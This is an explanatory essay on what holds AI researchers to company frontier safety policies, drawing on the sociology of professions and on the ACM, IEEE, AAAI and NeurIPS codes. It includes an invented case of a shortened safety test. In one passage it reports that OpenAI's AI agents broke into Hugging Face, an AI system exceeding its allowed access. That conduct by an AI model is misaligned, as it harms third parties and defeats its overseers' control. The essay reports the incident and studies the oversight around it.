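# Professional codes, self-regulation and AI researchers' compliance with safety policies

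## What ties an AI researcher to a safety policy

An AI company's safety policy sets out in writing which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it. The best-known policies come from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. (METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.) Executives approve these policies, but researchers and engineers carry them out by designing and running the tests, interpreting the results and writing the reports on which a release depends.

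AI researchers do not belong to a profession in the sense that doctors and lawyers do. A profession is an occupation with specialised knowledge that claims the right to train, admit and discipline its own members. Many professions also require a licence, which a regulator can withdraw for misconduct. Nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model, so when a safety policy becomes inconvenient, a researcher's reasons for keeping to it have to come from the law, the employment contract, people with authority inside the company, a professional code, colleagues or conscience.

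### What a safety policy contains

Most policies start from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make severe harm much more likely if a model had them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further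 development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on a model. Certain scores, fixed in advance, suggest that it may be near a threshold. Staff can follow these tests with "deep dives", which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. A good test has to draw out everything the model can do, which testers call elicitation, so they use the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model.

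The safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access and protecting its files from theft. The next step is sign-off. At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. The panel makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judge whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do based on it.

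Much of a researcher's compliance with a safety policy comes down to small decisions, such as which version of the model to test, how many attempts to give it, whether an odd result is a bug or a finding, and whether a training run may continue overnight. OpenAI tightened its rules on such matters after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the new routine. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

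OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Until training runs meet the requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads," OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

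### The ties, and what a breach costs

Legal duties fall on the company. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. A breach is discovered if a regulator, a journalist or an insider notices it. Under SB 53, the company pays at most $1 million per violation, and the researcher pays nothing. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares that maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The legal duty may not even apply to the policy that the researcher works under. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework for its legal obligations, alongside the voluntary one, and Anthropic has done something similar with a document that Gallagher considers much thinner than its main policy.

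An employment contract binds the researcher personally. A manager notices the breach, and the researcher can lose the job, often together with shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. But the contract obliges the researcher to follow the employer's instructions, so it supports the safety policy only while managers want staff to follow it. If managers want a shortcut, the contract works against the policy.

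Internal authority is the power of a person, team or board inside a company to delay, change or stop a project on safety grounds. Reviewers may notice a breach when they read a test report, or a colleague may tell them. The breach can then lead to a delayed launch, redone work and perhaps discipline. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, offers more than one recipient, promises protection from retaliation and updates its board on the reports every quarter. The effectiveness of such arrangements depends on who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's term. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that Google DeepMind's policy also relies on internal judgment, with little outside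 accountability.

A professional code is a written statement of duties that a professional body, rather than an employer, issues for its members. The body usually learns of a breach through a complaint and can then impose sanctions or restrict membership. In some professions, a person who loses membership can no longer practise, as the University of Oxford explained in a 2016 guide. The university also noted that people with no link to any accredited body may be doing AI research. An AI researcher expelled from a computing society can keep doing the same job.

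Peer norms are unwritten expectations that colleagues enforce through esteem, blame and hiring. Colleagues are most likely to notice bad work because they know what a proper test looks like and often work in the same room. Good researchers may avoid working with someone known for careless testing, and that reputation can last after the person leaves the job. But colleagues can only enforce norms they hold, so if the whole team sees shipping quickly as a sign of competence, a researcher who tests carefully loses standing.

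The remaining tie is conscience, and only the researcher is certain to know whether they have obeyed it. Researchers lose self-respect if they ignore their conscience, but following it may end their careers. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways a dissatisfied member of an organisation can respond: exit (leaving) and voice (protesting from within). A researcher who objects to a decision can use either, or protest first and leave later.

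### Pressures in the other direction

Launch dates put the most pressure on testing, because tests come late in the schedule and every earlier delay leaves less time for them. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security in the summer of 2026 had brought great cost and delays to frontier research. A researcher who causes a delay may have to explain it to colleagues whose projects are waiting. The pressure grows where managers promote people more readily for finishing models than for documenting doubts well. Pay in company shares adds to it by giving staff a personal stake in the commercial success of the model they are testing.

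Pressure can also influence the judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Crossing a threshold would have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but the room for such calls has grown. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

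Conscientious people can also be drawn to the argument that if a careful company stops, a less careful one will lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026 because, according to its current policy, if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

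The argument for staying in the race may be right, but that depends on whether a pause would give the lead to someone worse and whether the company that stays uses its position to make the field safer. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. An individual researcher can rarely check either point, yet can invoke the argument at every deadline, and it makes cutting corners feel responsible.

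### Professional and industry self-regulation

In professional self-regulation, an occupation regulates its own individual practitioners. A doctor who changes hospitals, for example, still answers to the same medical regulator. AI safety policies are a form of industry self-regulation, in which companies set rules for themselves, alone or together. A researcher is subject to these rules only through an employer, and the employer can rewrite them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company.

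Joint rules among companies are often weakened by free riders, members who enjoy the reputation of a shared standard without doing what it requires. OpenAI has proposed that the leading laboratories agree to limit how capable models may become before their developers demonstrate adequate safeguards. One purpose is to avoid putting careful companies at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Such an agreement would be easier to trust if a public authority could step in and impose penalties when self-regulation fails.

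### An invented example: three weeks of testing in four days

Hanna, an invented researcher, leads the cybersecurity tests at a frontier AI company whose policy resembles OpenAI's. A new model has scored just below the level that would indicate a High rating on the automated tests. She has planned a deeper, three-week test in which her team and outside experts will build tools around the model, give it many attempts at breaking into well-defended practice systems, and repeat any runs that fail for technical reasons. On Monday a rival announces a launch. Hanna's manager brings the company's launch forward, gives her four days, and asks her to sign a report that the model is below the threshold.

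A made-up example shows how much the missing time matters. Suppose that, if the model has the dangerous ability, each working day of testing has a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Fifteen working days would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵, about 79 percent, and four days with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 percent. If Hanna initially thought the model was as likely as not to have the ability, a clean result after fifteen days would leave a 17 percent chance that it does, and a clean result after four days would leave a 40 percent chance. Four days would have been enough if the testers had found something on day two, but the result Hanna has to sign is a clean one, which is weaker evidence after a shorter test.

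She may not be breaking any rule. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a deep dive happens at all, and a policy that did fix the timing could treat a useful delay as a violation. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and recorded this as a lapse, although the delay had made the tests better. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model many tries and keeping the best, but judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

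The law has little direct effect on Hanna, because no official sees her calendar and the company would pay any fine. Her contract gives her a reason to sign, since her manager is asking her to. A professional code may tell her to be honest about the limits of her work, but no professional body controls whether she may sign. She could file an internal report, anonymously if she likes, but only a handful of people know the test schedule, so her manager could guess who wrote it.

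Those with internal authority could enforce the policy if they know what happened. A report that gives only the scores will look like any other clean result. If Hanna writes at the top that the testers had four days instead of fifteen, and lists what they left out, the advisory group has grounds to order the full test. The chief executive can still overrule the group, but would then be accepting a documented risk. The other testers also know what a four-day test leaves out. If they all refuse to sign a report without that paragraph, the manager has a problem that one objector would not create.

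If one AI researcher refuses to do unsafe work, the manager can ask a colleague, who has no professional licence to lose by agreeing. In much of the United States and Canada, by contrast, the law reserves some engineering work for licensed engineers, so a replacement who signed unsafe work would also be risking a licence.

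## What the sociology of professions says about an occupation controlling its own members

For more than a century, sociologists have studied how occupations gain the kind of control over their members that engineering has through licensing, mostly by studying doctors and lawyers. Some saw professional rules as a restraint on the pursuit of profit, while others saw them as a way to secure it. Research on doctors at work also suggested that a profession can have the power to discipline its members but seldom use it.

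### Rules that restrain the market

In *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, a set of lectures from around 1900, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim observed that the public is largely indifferent to professional misconduct. Theft outrages almost everyone, but hardly anyone outside accountancy cares about careless bookkeeping, because outsiders do not know what the job requires. Durkheim concluded that professional rules survive only if the people who do the work form a group that makes and enforces them. He argued that the more often members meet and exchange opinions, the more kinds of conduct the group has a view on, and the more that view influences each member. One of his examples was the advocates' association, which held regular meetings and had an elected council to enforce its traditional rules.

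Durkheim observed that manufacturers and merchants had no lasting professional body. They met by chance or at an occasional conference, and any common life ended when the conference did. Their professional ethics consisted of vague phrases about loyalty and fair competition that nobody enforced. Durkheim wanted to revive the guilds in a modern form because he believed that the appetite for gain has no limit of its own. His theory implies that members will observe their duties best where the group is most stable and best organised. AI researchers are closer to one another than his merchants were, since many people at rival companies studied together and meet at conferences every year. But the only standing bodies that supervise their daily work belong to their employers.

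The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued in *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939) that doctors and business people both want success, by which he meant doing well at the work and gaining recognition for it. He rejected the popular idea that doctors are selfless and business people selfish. In his view, they differed in the conduct that earned them recognition. A business owner could advertise aggressively and turn away customers who might not pay, while a doctor who did the same would lose standing.

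Parsons also used this to explain misconduct. Sometimes money and reputation go to people whose work is poor or whose methods their colleagues disapprove of. Members who keep to the standard then miss out on recognition, and members who abandon it feel guilty and risk disapproval. Parsons thought commercialism in medicine and shady practice in business were largely normal people's reactions to this conflict. On his account, an ambitious tester at an AI company will be careful if careful testing leads to promotion, and if it does not, hiring more conscientious people will not help much. Parsons compared institutions in general terms and measured nothing, so his essay offers a reason to look at promotion records but not an estimate of how large the effect would be.

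### Rules that win a monopoly

In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), the sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson described professions in England and the United States as organised attempts to win social status and a protected market, whereas Durkheim and Parsons had largely assumed that professional rules serve the public. Reformers in an occupation first standardised its training. They then had to persuade the public and the state that certified practitioners were better than their rivals, and they appealed to principles other than their own income, such as service to the community. A code of ethics helps to make that case. Recruits accepted a longer and harder route into the work in return for protection from competitors who had not taken it.

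Doctors did not at first need superior knowledge to gain control over their work, and such knowledge alone would not have been enough. Larson, in *Professions Today*, a reassessment published four decades later, recalls that mainstream doctors won fierce battles with homeopaths before they had better results to show. Nineteenth-century engineers arguably had the stronger claim to a scientific basis, yet they never gained comparable control over their work. Doctors sold their services to many unorganised patients and had a common base in the hospital, whereas engineers depended on large and powerful employers.

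Larson now considers the 1977 book too abstract and too reliant on other historians' work. It treated each profession as united from the start, ignored that the classic professions were mostly male and white, and did not fit continental Europe, where the state often led professionalization. Larson still defends the book's link between certified training and protected jobs, and its comparison between doctors and engineers.

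If Larson is right, a profession has good reason to enforce the rules that keep outsiders out, and less reason to enforce the ones that expose members to complaints. But the monopoly also makes discipline possible, because an expelled member cannot sell the same service outside the profession. AI researchers are in the engineers' position, since they work for a few powerful companies. They also have little reason to seek a protected market, the usual motive for building a profession, while their skills are scarce and their pay is high.

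### Doctors who seldom disciplined one another

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist of medicine, studied what doctors did with the control they had won. In *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article of the late 1960s, he looked at how doctors' work was organised, while most explanations of bad doctors at the time pointed to poor education or weak character. The few existing studies had found at best a very weak link between a doctor's education and later performance. The doctor's work setting seemed to matter more, although Freidson called this evidence scanty and poor.

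Freidson argued that doctors can control a colleague only if they can see the colleague's work, can affect the colleague's livelihood, and are willing to act. A neighbourhood doctor who attracts patients directly has to please those patients, and other doctors rarely see what happens in the consulting room. A radiologist depends on referrals from other doctors, so has to satisfy them. In large clinics and university hospitals, doctors depend on one another and can see one another's work. Freidson expected standards to be highest there, as long as doctors were in charge. But the evidence suggested that doctors exercised less control over their colleagues than these arrangements allowed.

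Freidson's 1970 book on the medical profession described how doctors who lost confidence in a colleague commonly did not discipline the colleague but quietly stopped sending them patients. This protected the doctors' own patients, but the colleague went on practising among doctors with lower standards, where the critics could no longer observe the work. Something similar can happen at an AI company if a team avoids a careless tester and the tester moves to another team or employer.

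Freidson still defended professional control. In 2001 he compared three ways of organising work, which Evetts summarises in *Professions in Turbulent Times* as the market, the organisation and the profession. Consumers direct the work in a market, managers direct it in a bureaucratic organisation, and practitioners direct it in a profession. He thought professional control suited work that requires abstract knowledge and judgment in complicated cases. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is this kind of work. An executive can confirm that a test took place, but usually only another tester can tell whether it would have found the danger.

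According to Freidson, practitioners are the best judges of one another's work but are often reluctant to act on what they see. Larson also objects to treating profession and bureaucracy as opposites, because most professionals now work inside large organisations. Legal power still matters in those organisations. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, Freidson maintained in 1985 that doctors remained dominant, despite cost controls and the growth of for-profit medicine, because the law still empowered them to make medical decisions. AI researchers have no comparable legal power over the release of a model.

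### Who controls which work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in 1988 that professions compete for control of particular kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. A profession can therefore lose a task to a rival that has made a better claim to it, even if its own members have behaved well. Abbott originally described these contests in labour markets and education systems. Evetts points out that they now take place within organisations too, with accountants, engineers and personnel managers competing for key positions in large companies.

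At an AI company, the researchers who built a model, the specialists who tested it, security engineers, biologists and lawyers may all have a claim to decide whether it is too dangerous to release. Each group has its own idea of adequate evidence. Security engineers may assume that an attacker will eventually find any weakness, while the model's builders may want a demonstration before accepting a delay. Abbott's theory suggests that the outcome will depend partly on which group is in charge of the decision. A safety policy settles this for the time being by naming who writes the report and who signs it, but a reorganisation can change that.

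Julia Evetts, a British sociologist, distinguishes professionalism "from within" an occupation from professionalism imposed "from above". In the first, practitioners decide how to do the work, and their associations write the codes, control admission and investigate complaints. In the second, managers set targets, standardise procedures and audit the results, and call this professionalism. Employees often welcome the label because it promises them status and trust, but Evetts argues that the managers end up in control.

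Targets in teaching, medicine and policing drew attention to the work they measured, at the expense of other work. But standard procedures were also a useful check on people who were underperforming, and formal hiring rules opened careers that had depended on private recommendation. Evetts finds no established causal link between management control and a decline in professional values, and accepts that the two kinds of professionalism can support each other.

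Frontier safety policies are mostly professionalism from above, because the employer writes them and can change them. Researchers would show professionalism from within if they kept applying a standard after their company relaxed it, or after they moved to a competitor.

### How the Challenger engineers came to accept more risk

Professional standards can also slip while everyone is following them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber rings failed to seal it in the cold.

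Vaughan studied the official records and interviewed people who had taken part. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known since 1981 that the rings could be damaged in flight, although the design did not allow for any damage. When they found damage, they investigated it, calculated that the rings still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which gave them a precedent the next time they found damage. Over several years, damage that would have alarmed them at the start came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The engineers followed the required procedures at each step, and their colleagues considered their work competent.

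The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan argued that pressure to launch had already shaped what people at every level regarded as normal, and that the engineers' warning failed partly because they could not support it with the kind of data their own workplace required. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

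This is a serious problem for Durkheim's hope that a close-knit group will keep its members in line. The shuttle engineers did hold one another to shared standards, but those standards loosened over time. Testers at an AI company could loosen theirs the same way, without anyone lying or breaking a rule, if they accept a result slightly closer to a threshold, see no disaster after the release, and treat that release as the baseline for the next. Vaughan reconstructed one case that ended in disaster, so her book does not establish how often standards drift or how often colleagues stop the drift in time. It does show that the night before the launch, the engineers saw the danger but lacked the authority to halt it.

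### Five conditions for binding members

Together, these theories suggest that an occupation needs five things to bind its members: control of entry, shared training, work that colleagues can see, a sanction that can end a career, and a client or public to whom members owe duties. AI researchers have some shared training, and colleagues can see some of their work, but the other three are almost absent.

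Control of entry lets an occupation turn away people who reject its rules, and it makes membership worth keeping. Entry to frontier AI research is limited because few companies can afford to train the largest models, but those companies, rather than the occupation, decide whom to admit. Mittelstadt (2019) notes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that universities can have their software engineering degrees accredited, but that proposals to license computing professionals have had little uptake.

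Shared training can teach people which work to admire. Freidson describes a study of medical students at the University of Kansas who picked up the idea from their teachers that a doctor holds the patient's life in his hands. They then favoured specialties in which a mistake could kill, and looked down on safer ones such as dermatology. Many AI researchers have similar backgrounds in machine learning, but others come from fields with different customs, and AI researchers' training includes no equivalent of the supervised hospital year. No general rule of the field makes testing dangerous models a high-status specialty either. Given how weakly medical education predicted doctors' later performance, shared training may be the least important of the five conditions.

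People outside an AI company see only what it publishes about its work on a frontier model. Doctors who refer patients to one another can judge work done in other practices, but a tester at one AI company can seldom inspect a rival's tests. The colleagues best able to notice a careless test therefore tend to have the same manager and launch date as the person who ran it, and to own shares in the same company. Responsibility is also hard to assign. Mittelstadt observes that problems in AI systems can rarely be traced to one person, and that developers may never learn what effects their decisions had.

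The two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can punish a member with expulsion at most. Dismissal is a heavier penalty, but it applies only to one job, and the company decides what counts as misconduct. The next employer may be unable to tell whether a researcher was dismissed for carelessness or for obstructing a launch.

Doctors and lawyers owe duties to particular patients and clients, who can complain or sue. Mittelstadt points out that AI developers in private companies have no comparable fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put another person's interests first) to users or the public. Their main duties of that kind are to shareholders. Safety policies raise a further problem because the people they protect are often not customers. If somebody used a model to make a biological weapon, the victims would be strangers to the company, and nobody could identify them in advance.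 A customer who wants the model this week is easier to picture and more likely to contact the company.

An occupation could meet all five conditions and still fail to control its members. American doctors in the 1960s came close to meeting them, but Freidson found that they were unwilling to use much of their power. Licensing AI researchers would supply a missing sanction, but enforcement would still depend on researchers reporting their colleagues.

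### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found that many of them converged on a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Because of this resemblance, Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine. He argued that such principles have some effect in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

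Medicine has made its duties more precise largely in response to failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was mostly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. Later standards gave more weight to patients' choices. AI companies have also changed their rules after accidents, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but one company's rules do not bind researchers elsewhere.

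Medicine also has practical ways of applying its principles. Ethics committees consider difficult cases, boards punish negligence, and doctors treating patients rely more on hospital policies and earlier cases than on abstract principles. A developer told to make a system "fair" must first choose between conflicting meanings of the word, which may require different systems. Mittelstadt warned that agreement on the principle can hide disagreement about what it means until somebody has to build the system.

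Frontier safety policies, which companies began publishing after Mittelstadt wrote, are much more concrete. They narrow the gap in methods, although companies have only a few years of experience with the thresholds, and terms such as "adequate safeguards" are still open to dispute. New state laws have narrowed the gap in accountability for companies, but not for individual researchers. The comparison may also overstate how well medicine regulates itself. Mittelstadt acknowledges that centuries of professional standards have not entirely prevented negligence, and Freidson's work suggests that colleagues often do not punish it.

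Mittelstadt also recommended more attention to the ethics of organisations, arguing that the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them. For safety policies, this means a code addressed to individual researchers would not be enough if their employer kept control of the schedule and the final decision.

### Control without formal machinery

Frontier AI research may be small enough to manage without licences or disciplinary boards. Durkheim thought that formal rules matter less in a small group, where each member can see directly how the common interest depends on their own conduct. Freidson's description of one medical community offers some support. An informal "inner fraternity" of doctors there controlled access to hospital posts and desirable patients. Newcomers needed a sponsor from the group, and in return they took on minor tasks and consulted their sponsors on cases.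 Senior AI researchers could exercise similar influence through recommendations, invitations to collaborate and hiring decisions.

In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the philosopher describes a more dramatic example, from gene editing. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, helped bring together biomedical researchers and their societies, who adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist later edited human embryos anyway, other researchers ostracised him. Organisers of professional meetings withdrew his invitations, and no journal would publish his articles. Researchers were able to punish him this way even though he had no licence for them to revoke, but the Chinese government also imprisoned him.

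Reich told Stanford HAI that almost nobody could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had ostracized them over a model. He suspected that even someone who built a system claiming to predict criminality from faces would lose no professional opportunities. This was his impression in 2022, and there may be no famous outcasts partly because informal pressure stopped people earlier. But the gene-editing case differed from ordinary breaches of an AI safety policy because the moratorium set a clear limit, the scientist's work became public, and he depended on journals and conferences for his standing. A tester who signs off a rushed evaluation breaks no rule that the whole field has agreed on, and few people outside the company are likely to hear about it. Even if they did, a competitor short of skilled staff might still hire the tester.

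Informal control is therefore more plausible for flagrant acts, such as knowingly releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, than for the small decisions that make up most compliance. It could cover more of those decisions if companies published how many days each test took, how many attempts the model had and what the testers left out. Testers at other companies could then judge the work, much as doctors learn about one another from the patients they share.

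## What the written codes require and how they are enforced

Several associations have written standards for people who build AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code for everyone who works in computing, the engineering association IEEE has one for its members, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has one for AI professionals. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a code for the research submitted to it. A researcher who objected to a dangerous release could cite most of these documents. But none of the four bodies can stop a release, and their penalties mainly affect membership, conferences and publishing.

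### What a researcher would have to do

ACM (2018) based its code on the principle that the public good always comes first. AAAI adopted a version for AI professionals in January 2019, with few substantive changes. Under both codes, members should avoid harm and must report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to it. If management ignores the warning, members may have to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the situation carefully because a mistaken report can itself do damage.

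Suppose Hanna, the invented tester whose manager cut a three-week test to four days, worked under a company safety policy that required the full three weeks. The ACM and AAAI codes oblige members to follow existing rules, which include the "policies and procedures of the organizations to which the professional belongs". Hanna could therefore cite the written policy against her manager's instruction. But if the company rewrote the policy to allow four days, the new version would become the rule. She could break it only with a compelling ethical justification, should consider challenging it through existing channels first, and would have to accept responsibility for the consequences.

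Both codes require full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties", so a report on the test that left out the missing days would violate them, whatever the policy allowed. AAAI's code also leaves the final decision about whether to work on an assignment to the professional's ethical judgment, so it would support her if she refused to sign.

The clause on risk calls for "extraordinary care" with machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently "or it should not be deployed". The clause is less helpful than it first appears, because a company that released a model after four days of testing and kept testing it afterwards could argue that it had complied.

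Hanna would also have to decide whom to tell. ACM and AAAI members must protect trade secrets and other confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", a term that neither code defines. The company's board would presumably qualify and a regulator might, but disclosure to a journalist would be much harder to justify.

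The IEEE code is shorter and in some ways stricter. Members agree to put public safety first and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They do not have to try internal channels first, but the code does not specify whom they should tell. It has no clause about an employer's policies, so the shortened test would matter under the code only if it created a danger or made the report misleading. Members also promise to support colleagues who follow the code and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. These promises would apply to an IEEE member whom the manager asked to sign in Hanna's place.

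The NeurIPS code would apply to Hanna only if she submitted her work to the conference. She would then have to consider whether people could foreseeably use the technology to injure or kill, and describe the known or expected consequences. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include the necessary safeguards. The code does not apply when a company breaks its safety policy in work it never submits.

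Two honest members could disagree about how these clauses apply to Hanna's case, because the answer depends heavily on how they interpret words such as "appropriate" and "compelling". ACM presents its code as a basis for making decisions rather than an algorithm. The University of Oxford has warned that general codes may have little effect on people who choose to ignore them, and in a 2018 experiment, showing developers the ACM code made no measurable difference to their decisions.

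### A complaint to the ACM

ACM can discipline only its own members, including those of its special interest groups. Suppose Hanna's manager is a member and a colleague wants to report the manager for ordering a misleading test report. Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures, the colleague normally has 180 days to file a complaint, which should identify the relevant clauses and describe the facts.

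The chair of ACM's ethics committee reads each complaint first and may drop it. The chair and ACM's chief executive may also decline a case if "another organization or institution has a more substantial interest" in it, or wait until that organisation has dealt with it. A dispute about a company's own safety policy fits this description well, so ACM might decline or delay the case.

If the complaint goes further, ACM can either offer the manager a way to put things right or begin an inquiry. Staff or committee members interview those involved, read the documents they receive and consult experts if necessary, aiming to finish within six months. The procedures give them no power to demand test logs from the company, so the colleague would have to supply the evidence, probably from confidential files.

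The chair then decides whether the manager violated the code and recommends a penalty, which may be a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or ACM publications, suspension, or expulsion. If the manager disagrees, the chair can offer a hearing before three randomly chosen members of ACM's governing Council, two of whom must agree on any decision. Otherwise, the full Council holds the hearing. It votes by secret ballot on whether the violation more likely than not took place, and then on the penalty. Each decision needs the votes of three-fourths of all Council members.

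The manager has 30 days to appeal, and ACM tries to decide within another 60 days. The president used to decide appeals, but a committee now does. ACM also finished a wider update of its enforcement policy in March 2024, according to Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*. Hanna's company plans to launch in four days, but on the 2022 timetable, a case with a six-month inquiry, the minimum 30 days' notice of a hearing and a full appeal would last about ten months.

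### How often ACM punishes anyone

Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that ACM receives only five to ten complaints a year under its code, of which two to five are within scope and contain enough evidence to investigate. ACM receives far more complaints under its publication rules, about 100 a year, of which some 35 are actionable. It receives another 10 to 15 a year about harassment.

ACM normally keeps its findings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the code complaints concerned an unsafe product. It wants most violators to learn from their mistakes and return to good standing, and its lawyers warned that disclosing more would create a significant risk of defamation claims. Findings sometimes become known anyway, and in some cases colleagues have shunned offenders to a degree that went beyond the official penalty. A formal finding can therefore lead to the informal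 punishment that ACM tries to limit.

One expulsion did become public. In June 2021 the Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and banned Li from ACM publications until 2036. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, ACM and IEEE had set up a joint committee and hired professional investigators. They found that Li had given a student the names of the reviewers of the student's paper and the scores they gave, and had asked the student to write reviews for the reviewers to post. Li had also coerced the student into publishing despite the student's concerns that the results were wrong or falsified.

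A 15-year publishing ban is a severe penalty for an academic, but it would be much milder for a tester whose work appears in internal reports. ACM was also unusually well placed to investigate this case, because the misconduct took place in the reviewing for academic conferences, including one of its own. It would have much more difficulty seeing that a test inside a company had been shortened. As far as Wolf knew, only four of the ethics committee's 21 members in mid-2024 worked in industry. The committee was also exploring how the code might apply to people outside ACM.

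### IEEE's rule on employers

The bylaws of IEEE (2022) set out a similar procedure. Anyone may complain about a member within five years of the alleged misconduct, or of its discovery if nobody could reasonably have discovered it sooner. If the ethics committee takes up the case, a hearing board must find cause by a two-thirds vote, and the board of directors must then confirm the finding by the same majority. The directors can reduce the recommended penalty but not increase it. The penalties are an official reprimand, loss of a senior grade, suspension and expulsion. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension under the code's clause on harassment.

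Hanna's complaint would almost certainly fail before it reached a hearing. IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* excludes matters involving members' employers and explains that membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction. IEEE's answers to common questions advise members who want help with an employer to find their own lawyer or consult the employer. IEEE members have a duty to disclose dangers at work promptly, but these rules prevent them from doing so through IEEE's own ethics line.

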